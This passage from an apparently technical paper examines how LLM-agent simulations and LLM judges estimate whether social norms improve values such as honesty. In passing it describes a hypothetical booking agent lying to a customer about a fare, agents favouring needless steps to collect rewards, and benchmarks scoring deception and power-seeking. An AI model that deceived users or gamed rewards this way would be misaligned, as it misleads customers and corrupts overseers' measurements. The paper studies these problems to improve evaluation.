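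They also reproduced five published experiments and changed the parts that broke the requirements.

| Experiment | Change to the set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had to work out relationships from conversation | Share of groups in the pattern that theory predicts fell from 61% to 34% |
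| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on "as accurately as possible" | Messages lost their original meaning faster |
| Following the crowd | Agents heard others' opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally | Agents followed the crowd less |
| Growth of a social network | Agents chose friends after talking, without seeing how many friends others had | The pattern survived, with a few agents having very many friends |

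These results show that the original set-ups produced much of what the researchers observed. They don't show that the new versions are closer to human behaviour, which only human data can establish. The fake-news result is still a warning for estimating alignment, because one sentence in the prompt changed how much good any rule could do. A perfect rule against fake news could have reduced belief by 56 percentage points in the original simulation but only by 33 in the revised one.

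### Which way the errors push a norm's score

#### Models recognise the experiment

Given the instructions of the 576 studies, six recent models correctly identified the purpose in 65% of cases. Games about cooperation and competition were the easiest to recognise. In an earlier check of 39 papers, older models identified the purpose in 51% of cases. This problem may therefore get worse as models improve, although the two checks covered different sets of papers.

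A model that recognises an experiment may produce the textbook result. In the groups of three, some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. Such recognition pushes a norm's score towards the textbook prediction. If the standard lesson is that punishment sustains cooperation, a rule that introduces fines will probably score too high, and a rule with a reputation for backfiring will score too low. Before running a simulation, the designer can give the prompts to a separate model and ask what the study is testing. If that model guesses correctly, the scenario needs different wording or a less familiar setting.

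#### Simulated people comply too readily

Companies train most language models to be polite and cooperative. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They used a model without the usual safety training because they wanted the simulation to include the forum's disagreements and insults.

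Excessive compliance can make a rule's estimated relative alignment too high or too low. Suppose the score for honesty is the share of paid reviewers who disclose their payments, and a rule would raise it among real reviewers from 0.30 to 0.60, a relative alignment of +0.30. If simulated reviewers behave realistically without the rule but obey it almost perfectly, the score might rise from 0.30 to 0.95, or +0.65. If they are also honest without being told, it might rise only from 0.90 to 0.95, or +0.05, and the rule would look nearly useless.

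Even a model that can produce toxic text may put it in the wrong places. Tomašević and colleagues ran their simulated forum 30 times for 30 days each and compared it with 30 real 30-day periods. The numbers of users and new threads were similar, but the simulation had more comments and a higher average toxicity. Its opening posts were much more toxic than the real ones, while its comments were less toxic. A rule against toxic comments would therefore have too little to remove and would probably score too low, while the same rule for opening posts would probably score too high.

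The simulated users also had no memory of their own. Each decision drew on the user's profile and interests and a few recent posts. A real user who gets a warning may be more careful the next day, but these agents could react to an old warning only if the software put it back into the prompt. A simulation like this would therefore underrate a rule that works by deterrence. No rule changes were tested, so the similarities to the real forum show only that the simulation looks roughly right under one set of rules. According to the Lucas critique, patterns found under one set of rules may not hold under another, because people adapt to the change.

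#### Populations vary too little

In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that nearly all simulated survey respondents gave the same answer to some questions, and that the simulations exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Both errors are a problem when evaluating norms, because rules often matter most for a minority or for people who are undecided.

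Suppose reviewers disclose a payment whenever the expected penalty for hiding it exceeds the gain from hiding it. If those gains are spread evenly between €0 and €100, raising the expected penalty from €40 to €60 raises disclosure from 40% to 60%. If every simulated reviewer stands to gain €50, the same change raises disclosure from 0% to 100%. If every one stands to gain €70, disclosure stays at 0%. A simulation with too little variation can therefore make a norm look much more effective than it is, or completely ineffective, depending on the gain its reviewers share.

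Giving each agent a different profile helps only if the agent adopts it. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (*The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, 2026) examined separately whether agents adopted a set of values and whether they kept it. They took about 1,200 profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and gave each agent a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The agents then held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and limits on farmers' water use.

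More than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2–7% drifted away from them later. Moderate profiles tended to collapse towards traditional and survival values, so the errors didn't cancel out across the population. This would probably raise the score of a rule that appeals to tradition and lower the score of one that appeals to self-expression. Since the failures mostly appear in the first two conversations, a short interview with each agent before the simulation would catch many of them.

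#### The experimenter's wording supplies the stakes

People obey or break a rule because something is at stake for them, such as money or their reputation. A language model has neither to lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that researchers studying norms among language models often write the stakes into the prompts, so their results can't show which stakes, if any, the models bring with them.

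Merely asking agents a question can affect their behavior as a stake would. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and the program multiplied contributions to the common pool by 1.6. They switched three mechanisms on and off: discussion within the group, choice of partners by reputation, and a private question after each round about what others typically contribute and what one ought to contribute.

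The question, introduced to measure norms, was the only mechanism that raised contributions in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of 10. Discussion and choice of partners had small or inconsistent effects once the agents were answering the question. The models were small, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

If the agents answer such a question only when the norm is in force, the norm's score includes the effect of the question and is too high. If they answer it in both conditions, the baseline rises and leaves less room for the norm to improve on it, so the score may be too low. The safest approach is to ask nothing during the simulation and have the judge score what the agents wrote and did.

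Anagnou and Salge suggest removing agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. This test also works for forum rules. If simulated reviewers disclose just as often when nobody can detect or punish a violation, something other than enforcement makes them comply. The simulation then can't show whether a larger fine would do more good than a smaller one.

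### Using a simulation to choose a rule

Some simulations already compare ways of governing a community. In GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues, language models share a limited resource such as a lake full of fish. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that GovSim's agents cooperated more when a prompt told them that the lake would be empty if everyone took more than a certain amount. This result would probably score the principle too high for real fishing communities, because the agents knew exactly how their catches affected their payoffs. Real fishers usually have to guess, and people who are unsure of the limit can't apply the principle as precisely.

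Gupta and colleagues built a version in which agents have to learn the consequences from experience, and propose and vote on their own rules. They checked that it reproduces findings about people, for example that cooperation fades when punishment stops. But they ran this check with agents that follow simple programmed rules. The result supports their model of the lake and the penalties, but it doesn't show that language models react to punishment as people do.

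The personalities given to simulated people can affect the outcome as much as the rule does. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 25 residents who worked in three factories and needed resources to survive. The population quickly collapsed when prompts removed benevolence from all the residents, while prompts that encouraged benevolence stabilised the community. A rule requiring residents to share resources could look essential in the first community and redundant in the second, so anyone choosing a rule for real people would need to know which community those people resemble.

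Rules that happen to benefit from the simulator's mistakes will get high scores, so when an automatic search picks the best-scoring rule from many candidates, that rule's score will probably be too high. The search by Kumar and colleagues for better constitutions largely avoided the problem of simulating people, because its rules were meant for language-model agents.

Zhu and colleagues propose using their group simulations to pick out interventions worth testing on real groups. For rules that govern people, this use is more modest and more defensible. A forum's owners could simulate twenty versions of a disclosure rule and try the best three on real threads. Before doing so, they could also simulate a rule change the forum has already made and compare the predicted effect with what happened. That change should be too recent or too obscure to be in the model's training data.

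## Scoring each step for a value

The formula needs a judge to say how much better one state is than another, as well as which is better. Because it averages step scores, a score of 0.2 has to stand for the same amount of improvement at every step and on every path. Sierra and colleagues require only that each score lie between −1 and 1, and set no conditions on how the scores of different pairs of states relate to each other. Barez and Torr mention in a footnote that preferences might not be additive, but their formula still adds them.

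A language model acting as a judge can score a step in two ways. In state scoring, the judge rates one state at a time from 0 to 1, and the step score is the later rating minus the earlier one. In pair scoring, the judge sees both states and rates the change directly, from −1 to 1. The two methods can disagree even about the direction of a change. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that when language models compare two texts directly, they sometimes choose the one they rated lower individually.

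### Three consistency conditions

Reversing a pair should reverse the sign. If adding a disclosure to a thread scores +0.4 for honesty, deleting it should score −0.4. A loop that returns to the same state should sum to zero. And scores should add along a path:

$$\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s'')=\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s')+\mathrm{Prf}_v(s',s'')$$

Additivity implies the other two conditions. It also means that the judge is in effect scoring states, whether or not anyone asked it to. To see this, pick any state r as a reference point and define f(s) as the score for going from r to s. Additivity then gives

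$$\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s')=\mathrm{Prf}_v(r,s')-\mathrm{Prf}_v(r,s)=f(s')-f(s)$$

A perfectly consistent pair judge could therefore be replaced by a state judge without changing a single score.

A direct comparison of the first and last states can't score above 1, so three steps scored +0.6 each, which sum to 1.8, can't all be right. Consistent scores on a ten-step path can therefore average at most 0.1. If the reported degree of alignment for ten-step paths is 0.3, the step scores are not measuring change on a consistent scale.

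A sensible-looking formula can easily break these conditions, as Sierra and colleagues' own readings of equality show. One reading multiplies alpha's relative gain by how equal the two players are afterwards. It fails the reversal test, since going from winnings of (3, 3) to (12, 3) scores +0.19 and the reverse scores −0.75. The reading that tracks only personal gain passes the reversal test but fails the loop test, since going from 3 to 6 to 12 and back to 3 scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = +0.25. Such a loop can't occur in their game, because winnings never fall, but a conversation can return to an earlier state.

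### Endless apologies and circling bicycles

Suppose a forum rule requires users to apologise for insults. A pair judge gives each apology +0.3 for civility and each new insult −0.1, and one thread alternates between the two. Every round earns +0.2, although the thread ends up where it started. Over a path of ten steps, five rounds average 0.1 per step. A different rule that raises civility by 0.5 once, and keeps it there, averages only 0.05 over the same number of steps, so the formula would rank the apology rule higher.

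Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, met the same problem in the 1990s. They often add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

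Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the remedy. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and make the extra reward for each transition

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Extra rewards of this form never change which behaviour is best. Any other form can change it, unless one knows more about the environment. With γ = 1, the formula is exactly state scoring. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potentials to those in physics, where the energy needed to move against certain forces depends only on the start and end points. They prove a matching result for endless paths with discounting: the total reward depends only on the starting state exactly when the rewards come from a bounded potential.

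In reward shaping, the extra rewards are supposed to cancel out so that only the original task matters, and for tasks that end, the usual theorem sets the final potential to zero. The degree of alignment differs because it has no other reward underneath and measures the final state's score. Anyone who borrows code for reward shaping therefore has to remove the step that sets the final potential to zero. *Tev* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, departs from reward shaping in a similar way. Its step rewards are differences in a progress score and are meant to give credit for partial progress.

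Current agents still get stuck in loops. *HarnessMDP* (2026) shows that directly rewarding actions such as checking or revising can favour unnecessary steps. If a judge gave the booking agent +0.1 for every double-check, a rule requiring ten of them would score very well.

### Comparing states that differ by one message

Pair judges often fail the reversal test. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had three models compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The best model's verdicts didn't reverse properly for 25% of pairs, and the worst model's didn't for 76%. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four newer judges that had to pick a winner. The order of presentation decided the outcome for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge.

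*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that such figures make judges look worse than they are, because most of the inconsistency comes from nearly equal pairs. When GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier to understand, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart but only 66% of the closest. Errors on close pairs have little effect on a ranking of many texts, since they tend to average out.

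This defence doesn't work well for step scores. Consecutive states of a conversation usually differ by one message, so almost every pair is close. The earlier state also naturally comes first in the prompt, so a preference for one position pushes every step score in the same direction. That direction is hard to guess. When the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model favoured the first text 97% of the time for school texts and the second text 97% of the time for student essays.

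Asking in both orders and taking half the difference fixes the reversal problem:

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s')-\mathrm{Prf}_v(s',s)\big]$$

For example, scores of +0.3 in one order and −0.1 in the other give +0.2. Scoring both orders doubles the number of calls and doesn't fix loops. If a judge scores A to B, B to C and A to C at +0.3 each, the scores are inconsistent even if each one reverses perfectly, because the first two should add up to the third. The closest consistent scores, by least squares, are +0.2, +0.2 and +0.4. The size of such corrections is a useful measure of inconsistency. Feng and colleagues use a similar measure for plain verdicts, counting how many would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. They also found that having the judge write down its criteria first reduced inconsistency by 16% for reversals and 11% for rankings.

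State scoring passes all these tests by construction, provided the judge scores each state only once. If it rates a state 0.6 as the end of one step and 0.5 as the start of the next, the two ratings no longer cancel. However, state scoring is less sensitive to small changes. On a five-point scale, most messages won't change the rating, and the rest will change it by 0.25. A judge can also pass all the tests and still be wrong, for example by rating every state 0.5.

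### A lie that leaves no trace

A state score doesn't depend on how the state came about, so it can't reflect a lie that the state omits. Suppose the booking agent falsely claims that the €180 fare doesn't include a suitcase, and the customer books the €240 fare. A structured record would be the same if the customer had chosen the €240 flight for its departure time, so both conversations get the same score for honesty.

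Pair scoring doesn't help if the judge compares two such records, because the lie is in the action between them. The judge could also read the agent's message, but the score would then depend on more than the two states, so the scores around a loop might not sum to zero.

The better solution is to keep the transcript in the state, as recommended earlier for short conversations. The invented scores below are for a conversation in which the agent lies and later corrects itself.

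| After this event | State is the record | State includes the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False claim about the suitcase | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Correction | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Payment | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total change | 0 | −0.2 |

The step scores in the last column are −0.5, +0.3 and 0. They still add up correctly, but the lie now carries a lasting penalty. Reward shaping theory permits this, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines its potentials on whole histories. A shorter alternative is to add a field that lists false claims and whether the agent corrected them. Klassen describes the same device in a grid world where an agent must collect flags in order and the state includes the flags collected so far.

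Once the state includes the transcript, no state recurs, because a transcript only grows. An insult after an apology therefore produces a new state, and may reasonably score worse than the first insult. The loop test still works, but the designer has to construct the loops by hand. For three states from one conversation, the judge scores the steps from first to second, second to third, and third to first. No conversation goes from the third back to the first, but the formula defines a step score for any two states, and the three scores should still sum to zero.

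State scoring is therefore the best default for the booking agent, with pair scores on a sample of steps to check the direction of change.

### When one model writes the posts and judges them

Using the same model as simulator and judge is convenient, but its mistakes in the two roles may be related. Suppose paid reviewers on a forum disclose their payments either plainly ("the manufacturer paid me"), which deserves 0.9 for honesty, or vaguely ("thanks to the manufacturer for its support"), which deserves 0.5. Real reviewers use each wording half the time, so the true average is 0.70. A model that mistakes the vague wording for frank disclosure may write it too often, say 70% of the time, and also rate it too highly, at 0.8. Its estimate is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83.

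The simulator's error alone would lower the average by 0.08, and the judge's error alone would raise it by 0.15. Together they raise it by 0.13, which is 0.06 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 0.06 arises because the model, which plays both roles, writes too many of the replies it overrates. If the errors in the two roles were unrelated, such extras would tend to cancel out over many kinds of reply. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the problem, because reviewers rarely disclose anything without the rule.

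Swapping models can reveal this, but replacing only the judge may not be enough. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, points out that rescoring old transcripts with a new judge can't isolate a model's preference for its own family, because the simulated user's behaviour is already fixed in them. It therefore replaced the simulated user and the judge together and reran every conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 came first each time, but its pass rate was 68.4% with Claude in both roles and 50.0% with GPT-5.4 in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points in the first case and lost by 13.2 in the second. If those two agents had been a norm and its baseline, the sign of the relative alignment would have depended on which model played the user and the judge.

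Running all four combinations of two models as simulator and judge shows which role caused a change in the score, which replacing both at once doesn't. Suppose model A's simulations score 0.83 when A judges them and 0.70 when B does, while B's simulations score 0.72 and 0.69. Judge A is more generous than judge B by 0.13 on A's writing but by only 0.03 on B's. The difference of 0.10 is the sign of an error that A makes in both roles. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for conversation, requires the simulator and judge to come from different model families, but its main experiments use Gemini 3.1 Pro for both and swap only the judge as a check.

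Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies errors that several simulators share, and cautions that rules for spotting bad estimates from the models' outputs still need checking against human evidence. Averaging scores from more judges reduces random variation but not a bias they all have, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026).

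People should therefore score a random sample of states, some with the norm and some without, not knowing which are which. If the judge's scores are 0.12 too high with the norm and 0.02 too high without it, the relative alignment of the final states is 0.10 too high. Several people should score each state, since Feng and colleagues found that human verdicts were inconsistent for about a third of pairs in difficult tasks. This check detects the judge's errors but not the simulator's, because people can rate a simulated post accurately even if no real reviewer would have written it.

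### Text games with known answers

Researchers can test the whole estimate on annotated text games, because the program supplies the true transitions and people have already labelled the actions. The two best-known collections predate 2025. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) presents one of them, Jiminy Cricket, which consists of 25 text adventures from the 1980s with annotated source code. Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where theft is a 2 and murder a 3. The software also gives access to the complete state of the game, including every object and its location.

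MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, has 134 multiple-choice stories with over 572,000 scenes in total. Its labels cover deception, stealing, power-seeking and harm to other characters' wellbeing. A given choice always leads to the same next scene, so *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) takes the labels for a choice from the scene that follows.

A test needs three runs of the same agent, each with and without a norm such as "do not steal":

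1. The game supplies the transitions, and the labels supply the scores. This gives the reference value.
2. The game supplies the transitions, and the model judge supplies the scores. Any difference from the first run is the judge's error.
3. The simulator supplies the transitions, and the model judge supplies the scores. Any further difference comes from the simulator, including errors it shares with the judge.

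The labels apply to acts, not states, so the state must include a running total of the harm done so far. If the score is based on that total, the drop in score after each act matches that act's label.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable target for a simulation. It tested a small model, Llama 2 7B, on ten MACHIAVELLI games with and without an ethical statement in the prompt. On a scale where a random player scores 100, the statement reduced stealing from 90.9 to 80.3 but left deception at about 108. A good simulation should reproduce both the drop in stealing and the lack of improvement in deception.

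The labels are imperfect. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments from Jiminy Cricket, each with the preceding 15 turns. The workers agreed with the labels on whether a moment was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the whole label only 24% of the time. One reason may be that the original labels ignore what happened earlier in the game. Testing a judge on good versus bad is safer than testing it on exact severity.

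One newer option is *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the Jiminy Cricket games and harm labels for current language models. It saves the game at every step, so a researcher can return to any moment and continue both with and without a norm. Phan and colleagues also recommend dividing total harm by the number of steps when games differ in length, as the pooled formula does.

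The other, *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player controls androids. It records 680 branching paths and rates 63 options as +1, 0 or −1 for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. These ratings are the closest match to the formula's scale, but the benchmark's averages leave out the zeros, which a degree of alignment has to include. Some ratings are debatable, so a judge whose ratings differ isn't necessarily wrong. For example, shooting another android to obtain information is rated +1 for harmlessness because the information helps protect humans.

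Success in these games would show that the procedure works when characters follow a script, but real customers and forum users don't follow one. The older games may also be too easy for a simulator, since walkthroughs of them are probably in models' training data. Jiminy Cricket's source code is available, so researchers could rename the objects and rearrange the rooms before testing.

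## Choosing how far ahead to look

Every simulation needs a horizon, which is the number of transitions it runs before stopping. Sierra and colleagues run their prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, and Montes and Sierra run their tax society for ten transitions. Neither paper gives a reason for choosing ten, but the horizon can change a norm's score tenfold or change its sign.

### What a longer path does to the score

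When a step score is the difference between two state scores, the average over a path is the total change divided by the number of steps, l. The total change can't exceed the range of the state score, so the average shrinks towards 0 as l grows.

In the untaxed prisoner's dilemma, when alpha always cooperates and beta plays at random, the mean final inequality is 0.590 after 10 rounds and 0.599 after 100, so the outcome barely changes. But the degree of alignment, which is a step average, goes from −0.059 to −0.006. The advantage of the incremental tax over no tax also shrinks, from 0.0026 to 0.0003. Multiplying each step average by its horizon length l recovers the total change, which can then be compared across horizons.

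The end-state version doesn't shrink, but it depends on when the game is cut off. If both players choose at random, half of all first rounds leave one player with 9 and the other with nothing, so mean inequality after one round is 0.5. It falls to 0.28 after 10 rounds and to about 0.10 after 100, as lucky and unlucky rounds even out. Sierra and colleagues remark that random play leads to an egalitarian society, which is right for a long game but not for the ten rounds they simulated.

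Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, discuss the same difficulty for programs that collect rewards. One strategy may yield little reward for a long time and then a lot, while another yields a moderate amount from the start. They call such strategies "simply incomparable" over a finite time. In their example, the program starts in a worthless state and has a small chance at each step of moving to a valuable one, which it can never leave.

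A norm can work in the same way. Suppose that each week under a disclosure rule, there is a 2% chance that disclosing payments becomes a lasting habit on the forum. The chance that this has happened is 18% after 10 weeks and 87% after 100. Kearns and Singh define a "return mixing time", the number of steps after which the average reward stays close to its long-run value. A score with a much shorter horizon than that is a poor guide to where the forum will end up.

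### Other ways to weight the steps

One can also apply the discount factor γ from reward shaping to the step scores, with γ below 1. With differences of state scores, the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{l}\gamma^{d-1}\big(f_v(s_d)-f_v(s_{d-1})\big)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{d=1}^{l-1}\gamma^{d-1}f_v(s_d)+\gamma^{l-1}f_v(s_l)-f_v(s_0)$$

The weights on the states after the start add up to 1, so the discounted sum is a weighted average of their scores minus the starting score. The scores in the middle of the path no longer cancel, and dividing by l is unnecessary.

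Discounting also makes the cut-off less important. With γ = 0.9, all the states after the 22nd together carry less than 10% of the weight, so including more of them changes little. Someone still has to choose γ, and one defensible basis is the chance that the rule will survive. If the forum's owners have a 10% chance of replacing the rule each month, its chance of surviving to the next month is 0.9, which can serve as γ.

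Sierra and colleagues mention the opposite idea, that states in the distant future might deserve more weight because they might be more important. This is reasonable for a value such as a sustainable fish stock, but it puts the most weight on the states that a simulator predicts least accurately. If the weights keep growing, the score also depends on the cut-off, however far ahead it is set. Sierra and colleagues also suggest looking at the variance of the step scores, since some people may prefer steady improvement to ups and downs.

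Montes and Sierra also mention scoring every state on the path and taking the average or the minimum. The minimum can fall but never rise as the path gets longer. If each step carries a 1% chance of a threat, about 10% of paths contain one after 10 steps and about 63% after 100. Minimum scores should therefore be compared only when they use the same horizon.

### How simulator error adds up

A longer path gives the simulator more chances to go wrong. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. The measured decay of text simulators is often modest, but we can calculate how bad the damage could be.

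Let e be the total variation distance between the simulator's next-state probabilities and the real ones, at the state where they differ most. This distance is the largest gap between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of outcomes. If a real help desk grants 70% of refunds and the simulated one grants 69%, e is 1%.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, work with the overlap between the two distributions. For each outcome, take the smaller of the two probabilities, and add these up. For the help desk, the overlap is 0.69 + 0.30 = 0.99, which is 1 − e. Each further step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap that was there before, so after l steps at least (1 − e)^l remains. The real and simulated distributions therefore differ by at most

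$$1-(1-e)^l$$

Another way to picture this is to run reality and the simulation side by side, matched so that they take the same step whenever possible. Each step has at most a chance e of separating them. Once they separate, two state scores between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, which gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f_v(s_l)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[f_v(s_l)]\,\big|\le 2\big(1-(1-e)^l\big)$$

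With e = 1% and l = 10, the chance of separation is at most 9.6%, so the score of one norm can be off by up to 0.19. A relative alignment can be off by up to 0.38, because the errors with and without the norm may go in opposite directions.

| Error per step | Largest error in relative alignment, 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 1.58 | 2.54 |
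| 5% | 1.61 | 3.69 | 3.98 |

(The largest conceivable error is 4, when the truth is −2 and the estimate is +2.)

If state scores run from 0 to 1, as they did for the booking agent, all these figures halve. Assuming perfect scoring and no sampling error, an estimated effect of +0.24 would then be sure to have the right sign for up to 12 steps at an error of 1% per step.

Lobel and Parr's proof also covers errors in the scores. For state scores from 0 to 1, suppose the judge is off by at most j. The largest error in the end-state score of one norm is then

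$$1-(1-j)(1-e)^l$$

With j = 0.05, e = 1% and l = 10, this is 0.14.

The step average can make simulator error look harmless. With the same range of scores and an error of 1% per step, the largest possible error in a relative alignment falls from 0.019 at 10 steps to 0.013 at 100. But a lasting effect of 0.24 shrinks faster, from 0.024 to 0.0024, so at 100 steps the possible error is about five times the effect.

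#### The simulation lemma

The general result that a nearly accurate model gives nearly accurate scores is called the simulation lemma, and Kearns and Singh proved the original version. They required every single transition probability to be accurate to roughly

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2$$

where ε is the tolerable error in the result, N is the number of states, T is the number of steps and G is the largest possible return. For 200 states, ten steps, a tolerance of 0.1 and G = 1, that is about 2.5 billionths, ignoring a constant. Text has vastly more than 200 states, so this version is useless here. The version with total variation doesn't depend on the number of states.

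Other proofs add the same error at each step. At 1% per step, the two distributions would differ by 200% after 200 steps, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr's formula gives 87%. They use an example to show that the formula can't be improved in general. The example has two states that never change in reality, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. In the simulator, the good state turns into the bad one with probability e at each step, so the error after l steps is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^l. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress must come from training simulators differently, because a tighter analysis isn't available.

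#### Why the actual error may be far smaller

The worst case occurs only if every mistake is permanent, pushes the score in the same direction, and turns the best state into the worst. Most mistakes aren't like that. Suppose a simulator has a 1% chance at each step of wrongly deleting a reviewer's disclosure, but at each later step there is a 20% chance that a reader asks about payments and the reviewer restores it. The disclosure is wrongly missing in 4.3% of paths after 10 steps and 4.8% after 100, compared with 9.6% and 63% in the worst case. Errors that are the same with and without the norm also cancel in the subtraction, as the earlier comparison of two simulators showed.

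For text, e should count only differences in facts that affect the score or what happens next. Two models almost never write the same sentence, so the total variation distance between their raw outputs is close to 100% even if both are excellent.

### Short simulations from real states

A popular way to limit compounding error is to simulate only a few steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained programs to control simulated robots in tasks of 1,000 steps. They used what they call branched rollouts, starting their learned model from a state recorded in the actual environment and running it for only k steps each time.

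On a task with a hopping robot, lengthening the branches from 1 step to 15 during training worked best, but single-step branches kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but worked less well, and branches of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from effectively.

Their theory also shows how pessimistic worst-case calculations can be. The bound on the error has one part that falls as branches get longer and another that rises. In their first version, the best branch length is k = 0, which means not using the model at all. They then measured the model's error on behaviour it hadn't trained on. The error was smaller than the theory had assumed, especially with more data, and under a revised bound the best length can be one or more steps.

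Branches suit norms less well, because recorded states usually come from a world without the norm. A branch that starts in week eight of an unregulated forum predicts what happens if the rule arrives then, not what a forum looks like after eight weeks under the rule. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that branches resemble long real runs when the new behaviour is close to the recorded behaviour and the model is close to reality. A norm that works well may change behaviour too much to meet the first condition.

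A pilot can supply better starting states. If the owners try the rule on some threads for six weeks, they can start from the pilot's final states and simulate only weeks seven to ten. At an error of 1% per week, the chance that the simulation diverges from reality is then at most 3.9%, instead of 9.6% for ten simulated weeks. They need to do the same for threads without the rule.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes a method that adjusts the length of each run to the model's uncertainty. For norms, this could introduce a bias, because a simulator is likely to be less certain under a new rule, so the paths with the rule would stop earlier than the paths without it. If uncertainty determines the cut-off, both sets of paths should stop at the earlier of the two cut-offs.

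#### When a short horizon is better even for long-term goals

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that planning less far ahead can produce better long-term results when a program has learned its model from little data. In their tests on randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions, the best planning horizon became longer with more data. They attribute this to overfitting, because a longer horizon increases the number of strategies that could come out as the best, and so the risk of picking one that looks best only because of the model's errors.

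*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) gives theoretical and experimental support for the idea that short horizons are especially useful when a program sees only part of the state, as everyone in a conversation does. It also describes an extreme case in which looking ahead is pointless because actions don't influence later states.

These results apply to an automatic search through many candidate rules, where a short horizon may prevent a rule from winning through simulator errors. They don't apply directly to the score of a single rule. If the owners want to know how honest their forum will be in a year, a ten-week simulation leaves out 42 weeks of effects, however well it ranks the candidates.

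### A rule that does harm first and good later

Suppose honesty on a forum, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays at 0.50 without a disclosure rule. With the rule, it falls to 0.40 over the first two weeks as paid reviewers switch to vague wording and new accounts. Moderators and readers then learn to recognise these tricks, and honesty rises by 0.01 per week until it reaches 0.60 in week 22, where it stays. The table gives the rule's relative alignment for five horizons.

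| | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Step average | −0.050 | −0.014 | −0.002 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
| Average of states along the path | −0.075 | −0.078 | −0.059 | −0.012 | +0.044 |
| Same, with weight proportional to the week | −0.083 | −0.079 | −0.049 | +0.017 | +0.078 |
| Worst state | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
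| Largest simulator error in the end-state row, at 0.2% per week | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The end-state score turns positive after week 12, but the plain average along the path stays negative until week 23 because it includes the bad early weeks. The worst-state score never recovers. The step average is lower at 40 weeks than at 20, although the forum is more honest by then. If the simulation continues indefinitely, the discounted score is negative (−0.024) with γ = 0.9 and positive (+0.045) with γ = 0.97.

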